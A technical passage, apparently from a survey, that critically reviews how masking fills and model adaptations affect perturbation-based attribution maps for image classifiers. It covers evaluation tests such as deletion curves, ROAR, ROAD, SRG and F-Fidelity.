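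Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested whether the network uses the outline of a removed object. They masked each object exactly, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner of the picture, which kept the mask's area but left no recognisable shape. Layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the object-shaped masks and the highest with the rearranged ones, so it seems to reveal the least about the object through the mask's shape. When objects were covered in black or grey, the network could still recognise many sunglasses and obelisks from their silhouettes. It also often misclassified a prairie grouse covered in black as a black grouse.

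In a further test on 512 images, they made LIME maps with each method, covered the 20 highest-scoring regions with grey and measured the remaining accuracy. For 16×16 patches, accuracy was 0.70 with maps made using black, 0.61 with grey and 0.33 with layer masking. The maps made with layer masking, which adapts the network, therefore predicted the original network's behaviour better than the maps made with grey, even though the test also used grey.

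The Activation-Deactivation method of Chanchal and colleagues also tracks the mask through a convolutional network, but it starts from the complete image. At fixed checkpoints, it zeroes the activations that belong to the masked region. After each convolution, it calculates the visible share of every filter window and keeps a cell active only if this share exceeds a threshold, τ. Chanchal and colleagues prove that the adapted network gives exactly the original output when nothing is masked. They say that with layer masking, the adapted and original networks can give different outputs even on a complete image. But the published equations for layer masking seem to reduce to the original network in that case, so the difference probably comes from the implementation.

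Filter windows that straddle the edge of the mask mix visible and hidden values, a problem that Chanchal and colleagues call leakage. A higher τ switches off more of the cells computed from these windows but also discards visible content. All their experiments used τ = 0, which switches off only cells whose whole window is masked and therefore allows the most leakage. The next layer still has to process zeros, although they present the method as removing the need for a masking value. The bright line that Balasubramanian and Feizi saw suggests that zero isn't always neutral.

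The tests covered three networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. Chanchal and colleagues pasted minimal sufficient pixel sets onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network still predicted the original class. Sets found with Activation-Deactivation were 30–40% more robust on average than those found with other methods, and no constant fill was consistently second best. When the sets were pasted onto photographs of other classes, the original prediction persisted only about 20% of the time, even for sets required to keep at least 90% of the original confidence. The Activation-Deactivation sets also overlapped little with those found using constant fills, so the method selects different evidence rather than just adding pixels to the old sets. In the ibex and platypus photographs, its sets included part of the animal, which the sets from constant fills had missed entirely.

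### How early the suppression has to start

Suppressing a region inside the network works only if it happens before the region's influence has spread. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal, but "removal" there has an unusual meaning. They run a network on an image and on an edited copy without the cue, such as a bird photograph with a different background. At one layer of the first run, they replace the internal values at the cue's location with those from the second run, then let the network finish. They measure the share of the cue's effect that this undoes:

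W = [z(x) − z(swap)] / [z(x) − z(x without cue)],

where z is the class score before the softmax step. If the score is 8 for the original and 5 for the edited copy, a swap that gives 5.3 undoes 90% of the effect and a swap that gives 7.7 undoes 10%.

Swaps in early layers undid most of the effect. In 86–93% of cases, depending on the network and dataset, swaps beyond a certain point undid little of it. This point was at a median of 57–66% of the way through the network. By then, the cue's influence had spread to other locations or, in a transformer, possibly to the token that summarises the whole image.

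The finding shows that masking a region only in the later layers would leave much of its influence in place. Token dropping avoids this by acting before the first layer, and layer masking by acting in every layer. Leakage in Activation-Deactivation could be more serious, because hidden content that leaks through an early checkpoint may spread to cells that later checkpoints leave on. The finding doesn't mean that occlusion fails to remove a cue, because Wang and Lu kept only images in which removing the cue from the input had already lowered the class score.

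### Training on images with missing patches

Another option is to train the model on masked images. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of their networks with half of the patches removed at random. They blacked out the patches for the ResNet and dropped the tokens for the transformer. The new ResNet kept its predictions on masked images much more often than the standard one. The transformer behaved much the same with or without this training. Training a network of this size took about 20 hours on four GPUs.

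Balasubramanian and Feizi object that the retrained model is "only a surrogate" for the original. For example, a classifier might recognise dogs only by the muzzle, although most dogs in its training photographs also wear a collar. Random masks would often hide the muzzle during retraining, so the network may learn to use the collar as well, since that reduces its mistakes on those images. An attribution map of the retrained network would then mark the collar as important, even though the original network ignores it. Comparing the two networks' predictions on complete photographs wouldn't reveal the difference, because the muzzle is visible in nearly all of them.

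The objection does not apply if the retrained network is also the one in use. Someone who expects to need attribution maps can train with masks from the start and deploy that network. The map then describes the network that makes the decisions, although that network may use different evidence from one trained without masks.

Such training has to match the test. In the audio experiment by García-Peguinho and colleagues, training with zeros helped mainly when the test also used zeros as the fill. Even after such training, the mask's shape may still affect the model's output. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training had included many grey patches. It was generally robust to grey masks, but for classes such as sunglasses it still seemed to use the mask's outline.

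### Correcting the outputs with MCal

MCal, the method proposed in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leaves the network's weights alone and corrects its final scores. A classifier with m classes produces m logits, the scores before the softmax step. MCal passes them through an affine map,

R(z) = Wz + b,

where z is the list of logits, W is an m×m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. To fit W and b, the researcher needs pairs of complete and masked images. If c is the class that the network predicts for the complete image, and z′ are its logits for the masked one, the loss for that pair is

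−log softmax(Wz′ + b)_c.

The loss is low when the corrected output for the masked image gives a high probability to the network's original prediction. The loss is convex in W and b, so any local minimum is global. Fitting took at most five seconds in the paper's timing test. The number of parameters grows from 20 for four classes to just over a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the paper suggests a diagonal W or a penalty on large parameters when there are many classes.

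The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so the paper recommends a separate calibrator for each masking rate. For images, it uses 16 calibrators, covering rates from 0/16 to 15/16. For each masked image, an explanation method then uses the calibrator with the closest rate.

The table gives the missingness bias, measured as a KL divergence, for three image datasets, two sets of medical exam questions and three tabular datasets. "Built-in support" means excluding masked patches or words from attention, or using a tabular model's own handling of missing values.

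| Dataset | Uncorrected | Retrained | Built-in support | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue slides | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
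| Cardiotocography | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining's bias was about one-eleventh of MCal's. The comparison favours MCal, because it had a separate calibrator for each masking rate, while one retrained network had to handle all of them. With a single calibrator, MCal usually did worse than retraining. A model's built-in support for missing values can more than double the bias, as the last two rows show.

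A low divergence means only that the predicted classes have the right overall shares, so the paper also reports accuracy on three of the datasets. Calibrated models were about as accurate as the originals, or better, at every masking rate.

### What MCal's objective rewards

The loss uses the original prediction as its target even when the mask has hidden the evidence for that prediction. The calibrator has no access to the hidden region, so it can at best estimate how the network would probably classify the complete image. In the earlier example of 100 scans, a mask hides 15 of the 50 tumours. If the network classifies every complete scan correctly, and the 65 scans without a visible tumour all produce the same logits, the loss is lowest when the calibrator gives those scans a tumour probability of 15/65, or about 0.23. This is a sensible estimate of the chance that the mask hides a tumour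 in one of these scans.

The estimate can mislead if something else in the picture is correlated with tumours. Suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a bright border, which appears in 14 of the 15 scans with a hidden tumour but in only 5 of the 50 healthy ones. The original network's logits shift only slightly when the border is visible. The calibrator can amplify this shift, and the loss is lowest when scans with a border get a tumour probability of 14/19, or 0.74. Covering the tumour then lowers the score much less than it should, and the border appears to matter even though the original network hardly used it. Conditional fills have the same weakness, as the zebra's flank showed, but they produce a picture in which a researcher can see the restored evidence, and the calibrator does not.

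The corrected probabilities also mean something different from the original ones. If the network gives a complete scan a tumour probability of 0.55, it predicts "tumour", and the calibrator's target is 1. On complete images, the calibrator can match every target by multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, and a larger number always lowers the loss. In this case, the loss is convex but has no minimum, so the final probabilities depend on when training stops. A penalty on large parameters would prevent this.

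MCal can't change the ranking of patches in some occlusion maps. When a classifier's only output is L, the log-odds of "tumour", MCal replaces L with aL + b. Sliding-patch occlusion covers the same share of the image every time, so the same a and b apply at every position. As long as a is positive, the patches keep their order, and a patch that ranked too high because of its fill still does. The ranking can change if there are several classes, or if the method mixes masking rates, as LIME does.

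The evidence that MCal improves attribution maps is weaker than the evidence that it reduces the bias. On brain scans, the paper kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP scored highest and measured how far the probability of the original class fell. It fell less for the calibrated model, which the paper takes as a sign of more accurate scores. But the calibrator is trained to keep the model's original prediction when patches are missing, so the probability would probably fall less even with randomly chosen patches. Repeating the test with random patches on both models would show how much of the improvement comes from this training.

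### Correcting the confidence

A related correction concerns uncertainty calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right for 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.80. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that explanation methods use. An occlusion score is a difference between two probabilities, so it is hard to interpret if a confidence of 0.80 means something different on masked images.

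An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), reports that recalibration keeps the model's original predictions and makes the maps match the locations of objects better. The closer match is good evidence for the maps only if the model really uses the objects.

Keeping the model's predictions makes it easier to argue that the map still describes the original model, but it limits what the correction can repair. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, divides all the logits by one positive number. This changes the confidence but never the top class, so a model that classifies a masked tumour scan as healthy will still classify it that way. In the MCal experiments, temperature scaling left the missingness bias unchanged on all three tabular datasets.

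### Weighting images by how normal they look

In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) leave the classifier unchanged and try to reduce the influence of abnormal images on the attribution map. A second network gives each masked image an inlier score, which measures how closely the image's features match those of the best-fitting class. An entirely grey image scores 0 and the original scores 1. Training the second network for ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics processors.

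Their version of RISE multiplies each class probability p by s before adding up the masks M:

S = Σ p · s · M.

An abnormal image therefore contributes less to the map, but its low weight reduces a pixel's score just as a low probability would, instead of counting as missing evidence. For example, if the classifier gives every masked image a probability of 0.5, no pixel matters. Yet if the images that show one pixel have an average s of 0.8 and those that show another average 0.4, the first pixel scores twice as high. Dividing each pixel's total by the sum of its weights, Σ s · M, would give both a score of 0.5. Without this step, the map partly shows which pixels make an image look normal.

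For sliding-patch occlusion, the printed formula has the opposite effect from the one intended. It scores a region by

p(original) − p(masked) · s.

If covering a patch of grass leaves the probability at 0.90 but makes the image look abnormal, with s = 0.5, the grass scores 0.90 − 0.90 · 0.5 = 0.45. Ordinary occlusion would give it 0. The more abnormal the image, the higher the covered region scores. The printed formula lacks a closing bracket. Placing it after p(masked) would give [p(original) − p(masked)] · s, which would lower the scores of abnormal images as intended. But the rest of the paper consistently multiplies the masked image's probability by s, which supports the reading used in the example.

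Qiu and colleagues tested their version of occlusion by removing pixels in order of their scores and averaging the class probability along the way, where a lower average is better. Their version beat the original in one of four combinations of network and dataset, lowering the average from 0.179 to 0.152, and did worse in the other three. It did better in all four when they also multiplied the probabilities in the test by s, but the test then used the same correction as the method.

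In a user study, 39 people preferred the new maps to the old ones for RISE, occlusion and LIME. Qiu and colleagues chose the pictures from those in which the two maps visibly differed. The participants saw only each picture and its two maps, so they could judge which map looked more plausible but not which was more faithful to the classifier.

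## Checking the fill and the resulting ranking

Researchers can test their choice of fill, or their adaptation of the model, before relying on any map. They can cover parts of a picture whose importance they already know or can guess, and check whether the model responds as it should. Once they have a map, they can remove regions from highest score to lowest and check whether the class probability falls faster than when they remove regions in random order. Both tests also need a fill, which limits what they can prove.

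### Covering regions that should not matter

Suppose covering a dog's head with grey lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.60. To judge this drop, the researcher covers 19 randomly placed regions of the same size and shape, one at a time. If the largest of those drops is 0.20, the head ranks first out of 20. A region no different from the others would rank first one time in 20.

The comparison is fair only if the fill disturbs the network about equally in all these places, so good control regions resemble the tested region in brightness and texture. If the tested region is a superpixel that follows the dog's outline, the researcher can place the same dog-shaped mask on the background to see how the network responds to a patch of that shape while the dog is still visible.

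Random regions may contain real evidence, so it also helps to cover regions that are probably irrelevant, such as patches outside a box around the object. If covering them lowers the score with only one fill, that fill is the likely cause. If the score falls by a similar amount with several unrelated fills, the network may well use the background.

The researcher should also look at which classes replace the original one. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf show photographs in which they deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels. Most of the content was still visible, but both a ResNet and a vision transformer changed their predictions. If the same unrelated class appears for many different photographs, the fill is probably responsible, because the photographs have little else in common. Class names often reveal the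 cause of such a shift, as "crossword puzzle" did for scattered black squares, while the KL divergence measures only its size.

Covering the whole input with a constant fill shows which class the model predicts from the fill alone, as García-Peguinho and colleagues found when they covered entire sound clips. This test is less useful for an inpainter, which has no surroundings to work from and so generates a picture unrelated to the input.

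### Covering something that should matter

A fill can pass all these tests by removing nothing. The researcher also needs a region whose removal should change the output, and can create one by pasting an object into a photograph. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog", and pasting in a tennis ball lowers this to 0.40. Covering the ball should bring the probability back to about 0.90. If a grey patch brings it back only to 0.70, the patch itself lowers it by about 0.20. The original photograph supplies a reasonable value for F, the score without the ball, which normally can't be observed. The test is imperfect because a pasted ball can leave edges and lacks a natural shadow.

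The two kinds of control are most informative when used together. In this hypothetical example, the original probability is 0.90 and the network is known to rely on the region in the third column.

| Fill | Irrelevant region covered | Important region covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.10 | The fill removes the content and does little else |
| B | 0.45 | 0.08 | The fill disturbs the network |
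| C | 0.89 | 0.86 | The content survives, or the fill restores it |

Fill C would also produce these numbers if another part of the picture contained the same evidence. Covering both parts together would show whether it does.

### Measuring a fill by random removal

Blücher and colleagues measure a fill's reliability with the reference out-of-model-scope score (R-OMS). They cover more and more superpixels in a random order and record the probability of the class that the network predicted for the original picture. The score is the average of this probability over all the amounts removed and many random orders. A high score means that the network still assigns a high probability to the original class when random parts are missing.

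The score uses the probability of the original class because this normally keeps falling as the photograph is damaged further. The highest probability of any class would be a simpler score, but it can rise when the network becomes confident that the damaged photograph is, for example, a crossword.

The comparison covered five fills:

- the dataset's mean colour
- the same region from a random training image, which is a marginal fill
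- a single colour drawn from the image's own colours
- a classical inpainting algorithm that continues the surrounding pixels
- a diffusion model

The choice of fill affected the score most, followed by the number of superpixels and the choice of network. The shape of the superpixels mattered least. Diffusion scored highest. Training-image fills scored low because the pieces, though taken from real photographs, didn't match the rest of the picture. The three simple fills did better with a few large superpixels, while the two inpainting methods did better with many small ones, since small gaps are easier to fill convincingly.

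The R-OMS score detects disturbance but can't show that the content is gone, so a high score has the same weakness as Fill C in the table. A fill that left every pixel unchanged would keep the probability at 0.90 throughout and beat every real fill. Filling each superpixel with its own mean colour would also score well because it hides so little, and so would a diffusion model that paints a new dog over the old one.

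A comparison with token dropping partly answers this objection. On a vision transformer, Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion fills and dropped tokens gave closely matching scores, and that the network's internal features for the remaining patches were also similar. Token dropping can't restore anything, so restored content is unlikely to explain most of diffusion's high score in that experiment. But the experiment removed patches at random, which usually leaves part of the object visible, so it doesn't show what happens when a mask covers the whole object. Inpainters are most likely to replace the object with a different one in that case.

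### Deletion curves

After checking the fill, the researcher can check the map. A deletion curve shows the probability of the original class as regions are removed in order of their attribution. If the map is right, removing the most important regions first should lower the probability quickly, and removing the least important first should keep it high for longer. This example is hypothetical:

| Share of the picture removed | Most important first | Least important first |
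|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.65 |

A smaller area is better for the most-important-first curve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) confirms this for the standard deletion test. One equation in the paper by Blücher and colleagues swaps the labels for the two directions, but the paper's next equation and the surrounding text have them right.

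Many studies report an insertion curve instead of the least-important-first one, starting from a fully covered picture and restoring the most important regions first. Restoring only the most important quarter of a picture gives the same image as removing the least important three-quarters, so with the same fill the insertion curve is the least-important-first curve read backwards, and the areas under the two curves are equal. However, the standard insertion test starts from a blurred picture, while the standard deletion test sets pixels to zero, so the insertion and deletion areas in a paper may come from different fills.

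The fill can also reverse which removal order does more harm. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is), with the most negative gradients first. When they filled removed pixels with the dataset mean, removing the top-ranked pixels did the most harm, as expected. When they filled with the brightest value, removing the bottom-ranked pixels did the most harm.

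Subramanian and colleagues suggest that what matters most is whether the fill preserves the edges of the digit. A simpler explanation comes from the gradient itself. Replacing pixel i with a fill changes the loss by roughly

g_i · (fill − x_i),

where g_i is the gradient and x_i the pixel's value. For a top-ranked pixel, g_i is negative. A bright fill makes the bracket positive or zero, so the loss falls and the prediction improves. A dark fill makes the bracket negative or zero, and the loss rises. The ranking correctly identified pixels that the network wanted to be brighter, but whether "removing" them did harm depended on the colour of the fill.

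### Forty set-ups and the area between the curves

Blücher and colleagues measured how much such choices affect comparisons between attribution methods. They combined the five fills with four numbers of superpixels, from 25 to 5,000, and two ResNet-50 networks to make 40 set-ups. In each, they used 100 ImageNet photographs to rank five common methods and a random order.

The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions were removed first and 23 when the least important were. Someone promoting a method could often have found a set-up in which it did best. In the set-ups with the lowest R-OMS scores, the random order beat established methods in both tests, a clear sign that the fill was determining the result.

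Part of the disagreement arises because the fill limits how much a map can improve on a random order. The R-OMS score is the average area for a random order. If a fill makes a network fail almost immediately, this area might be 0.10, so even a perfect map could improve on it by only 0.10 in the most-important-first test. The least-important-first test leaves much more room for improvement. With a gentle fill, the most-important-first test leaves more room.

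Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other to get the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). For the curves in the table, the SRG is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. If a random order had an area of 0.50, the map would be better than random by 0.20 in one test and 0.15 in the other, which also add up to 0.35. The random area cancels out, so a random map scores zero on average whatever the fill.

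With the SRG, the 40 set-ups produced only 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The score of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output backwards through the network, also became more stable. Its variance across the set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate tests.

The area for a random order cancels out of insertion minus deletion only if both curves use the same fill. If that area were 0.55 with blur and 0.15 with black, a random map would score 0.40 when insertion used blur and deletion used black. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *Learn to Rank* (2026) both report insertion minus deletion, so readers need to know which fill each curve used.

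Agreement between set-ups doesn't prove that a ranking is right. Suppose grey patches disturb a network most on bright, textured areas, and a map ranks those areas highest only for that reason. Removing them first lowers the score quickly, and leaving them until last keeps it high. The map therefore gets a good SRG, even though it only shows where grey patches disturb the network. The SRG removes the average effect of the fill, but not an effect that varies with the content.

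### When black patches make every method look alike

On medical images, a deletion test with an unsuitable fill can reveal little. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) evaluated attribution methods for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches by filling them with black, white or the image's minimum value, and by attention masking, which excludes them from the network's calculations. The table gives the areas for removing the most important patches first. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are attribution methods that use the network's gradients.

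| Order of removal | Black | Minimum value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With black patches, all six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so none was clearly better than random. The patches were ten standard deviations below the average, darker than anything in the test scans. With three classes, a network that ignored the scan would average about 0.333, so the black patches seem to have destroyed most of the useful output before the order of removal could matter. Attention masking separated all the methods from the random order.

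Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the patches are removed. Their evidence is weaker at the top of the ranking, where the confidence intervals of the two best methods overlap in every column. They have much stronger evidence that black was a poor fill. Their attention-masking results also confirm that the random area cancels when both curves use the same kind of removal. The random order had an insertion area of 0.505 and a deletion area of 0.512, so the difference was almost zero, compared with 0.30 for Grad-CAM.

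A ranking can fail to beat a random order for reasons other than the fill. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for attribution methods applied to detectors of AI-generated images. The evidence in such images is a texture spread over the whole picture, so there may be no compact region for an attribution map to highlight.

### Grading a map with its own fill

If a researcher makes a map by covering regions with grey and then tests it the same way, the test unfairly favours the map, because the map was built from the network's responses to grey patches. A good result shows that the map predicts those responses, which may be worth knowing, but it isn't independent evidence about what the network uses in ordinary photographs.

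Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage by computing Shapley values with four fills and evaluating each set of values with all four. For three of the evaluation fills, the values computed with the same fill scored highest. For the fourth, they came within 0.002 of the best score. The largest gap between a matching fill and another one was about 0.07, which is considerable given that the best SRG was 0.47. But even the Shapley values with the worst-matching fill scored 0.40, ahead of LRP at 0.35 and single-region occlusion at 0.33. A matching fill can therefore determine which method ranks higher when scores are close, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking.

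Some recent work still uses matching fills. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) replaces pixels with noise computed separately for each image, both in its own method and in the deletion test used to evaluate it. The stated aim is to keep the images as close as possible to the training data. This is sensible, but a second test with an unrelated fill would show how much the result depends on the noise.

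The problem is more direct when a method optimises the test itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* searches for rankings with the best areas under the insertion and deletion curves, so good scores show that the search worked, not that the network used the highlighted pixels. The study also evaluates the rankings with two kinds of perturbation and measures how far the scores depend on the choice. *Learn to Rank* averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, and adds other tests to check that its results don't come only from what it optimised. An average can hide the fact that a method does very well with one fill and badly with another, so it is better to report the results for each fill as well.

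*MambaLIFT* (2026) uses a simple procedure that others could copy. It fixed its settings on separate calibration images and chose mean-colour replacement as the main test in advance. It then graded the maps on 1,000 held-out images and repeated the comparison on the same maps with a blur of σ = 10. Choosing the main test in advance prevents researchers from selecting whichever fill favours their method.

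### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid off-distribution images by retraining the network on them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a constant colour.
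3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. They found that many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did better.

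Retraining solves one problem but changes what the test measures. The new network's accuracy shows how much information about the class remains in the altered images, whether or not the original network used it. For the classifier that recognises dogs only by the muzzle, a perfect map marks the muzzle. With the muzzle removed, the new network can learn to use the collar and remain accurate, so the perfect map gets a poor grade. A drawing of each dog's outline could get an excellent grade without any reference to the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that if several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

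### Reading the class from the shape of the mask

ROAR's constant colour also lets the new network detect which pixels are missing, and their arrangement can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, but removing those pixels leaves a gap in the same place, and a retrained network can use the gap to find the answer. Accuracy then doesn't drop, so the good map fails the test.

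Rong and colleagues describe this with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which the test is meant to measure. The next is the information in the mask alone, and the last is what the mask would add once the altered picture is known. If the fill is a constant colour, anyone can recover the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and does not cancel any of the mask's contribution. In the left-or-right example, with both sides equally common, the mask supplies the full one bit of information about the class and the remaining pixels supply none.

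Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

A mask can also reveal the answer without retraining. When Subramanian and colleagues kept only the two highest-ranked of a digit's 784 pixels, accuracy was still 99.5%, compared with 55% for two random pixels. They suggest that the networks rely too heavily on a small cluster of pixels. But they ranked the pixels using gradients calculated from the correct label, and the pixels they kept were central for a one and off-centre for a zero, so the choice of pixels may have given the network the answer.

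### ROAD's less visible fill

ROAD (remove and debias), Rong and colleagues' alternative, makes the mask harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. If the neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the pattern.

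Rong and colleagues graded eight attribution methods and compared the rankings from the two removal orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. When they filled the removed parts with a constant colour and retrained the model, the correlation was −0.01. Of the four versions of integrated gradients they plotted, one came last in one order and first in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

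Retraining also became almost unnecessary. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when the fill was a constant colour. Grading one method took 33 seconds without retraining and 65 minutes with it.

These results are good evidence that visible masks caused much of the earlier disagreement, but weaker evidence that the new rankings are right, because two tests can agree and share the same error. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found one such error, a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. A likely reason is that a blurry map marks large connected areas for removal, while a sharp, scattered map leaves neighbouring pixels that ROAD can use to reconstruct the missing values. Removing the pixels marked by the scattered map then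 removes less information, even if they are the right pixels.

### Why good maps can do worse than random

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for the poor scores that attribution methods get under ROAR. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions, so pixels with strongly negative attributions remain. These often belong to the object, and a retrained network can recognise the class from them.

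Part of a dog can count against "dog". Suppose that "dog" and "wolf" are the only classes and have equal scores before the softmax step. Grey fur raises the score for "dog" by 1 and the score for "wolf" by 3. The probability of "dog" then falls from 0.50 to 0.12, even though its score rose. The fur therefore gets a negative attribution and stays in the picture, where it helps a new network tell dogs from cars.

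Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning. The version that takes the least compute fine-tunes only the network's final layer, needs 10% of the training images, and runs about 100 times faster than retraining. The fine-tuned network also stays closer to the original, because its earlier layers still extract the same features.

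Cai and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. All three did worse than random with ROAR. When the test kept the highest-ranked pixels, integrated gradients consistently came first. They take this as support for their tests, because theory led them to expect that result. But a test can give the expected result without being correct. Integrated gradients also benefited from matching, as Shapley values did, because its reference image used the same values as the fill.

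The tests can also give unexpected results. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the area between the curves for keeping and for removing the most relevant pixels, after fine-tuning the final layer. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 points for a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for a Swin transformer, barely better than random. Averaging its maps over noisy copies of the image raised the transformer's score to 30.1. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects can cancel along the method's straight path from the reference image to the real one.

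### Testing the test with damaged maps

It is hard to tell which grading method to trust when the correct ranking of maps is unknown. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) built a set of maps with a known ranking. They took maps from an established method and replaced increasing shares of each with random noise, from 0% to 100%. A sound grading method should rank the maps from least to most noisy.

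Their own test, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes a copy of the network once on images with randomly chosen parts missing. Because no attribution method is used to choose these parts, the training masks can't reveal the class. To grade a map, the test removes a random selection of its top-ranked pixels, up to the largest fraction of the image removed in training. If that limit is 10%, the test can remove at most 5,017 pixels from a 224×224 image. For a map that marks 20% of the image as important, it removes a random half of the marked pixels.

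The table shows how closely each test recovered the known order of the maps when it removed important pixels. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse. "Partial removal" limits how many pixels the test removes but skips the fine-tuning.

| Dataset and original maps | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
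| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100. In three of the four rows, partial removal alone did as well as F-Fidelity, so the fine-tuning made a clear difference only for the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100. All four tests recovered the correct order when they removed unimportant pixels and kept the important ones, which supports Cai and colleagues' preference for that approach.

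This experiment is one of the better ways to judge a grading method, but it covers only one kind of error. Noise turns a compact map into a scattered one, but a wrong map can also be smooth and plausible, such as one that marks the dog when the classifier uses the lawn. F-Fidelity also grades the map on a fine-tuned copy of the network, which may use different evidence from the original.

### Painting in the runner-up class

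Cohen, Chefer and Wolf use inpainting to grade maps instead of making them. They use Stable Diffusion to paint the network's second-ranked class over the patches that the map ranks highest, covering between 10% and 50% of the picture. If the network's top prediction for a photograph is "dog" and its second is "wolf", the prompt is "wolf", and the map gets credit only if the prediction changes to "wolf". Changes to other classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle", don't count, which excludes many of the errors that black or blurred patches cause.

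They also had to exclude classes that Stable Diffusion can't generate well. For each class, they generated 20 pictures and kept the class if the network recognised at least half of them. This left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for the ResNet and 704 for the transformer, so the grades provide little information about the more specialised classes.

The new test changed the ranking for the convolutional networks. SmoothGrad came first with deletion, blur and mean colour, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranked highest with inpainting. Inpainting also separated the real methods more clearly from random maps. On a scale where the gap between the best and worst grades is 1, the average distance from random for a VGG network was 0.55 with inpainting, 0.42 with blur, 0.18 with deletion and 0.10 with mean colour. For the transformer, however, blur did slightly better than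 inpainting, 0.59 to 0.57.

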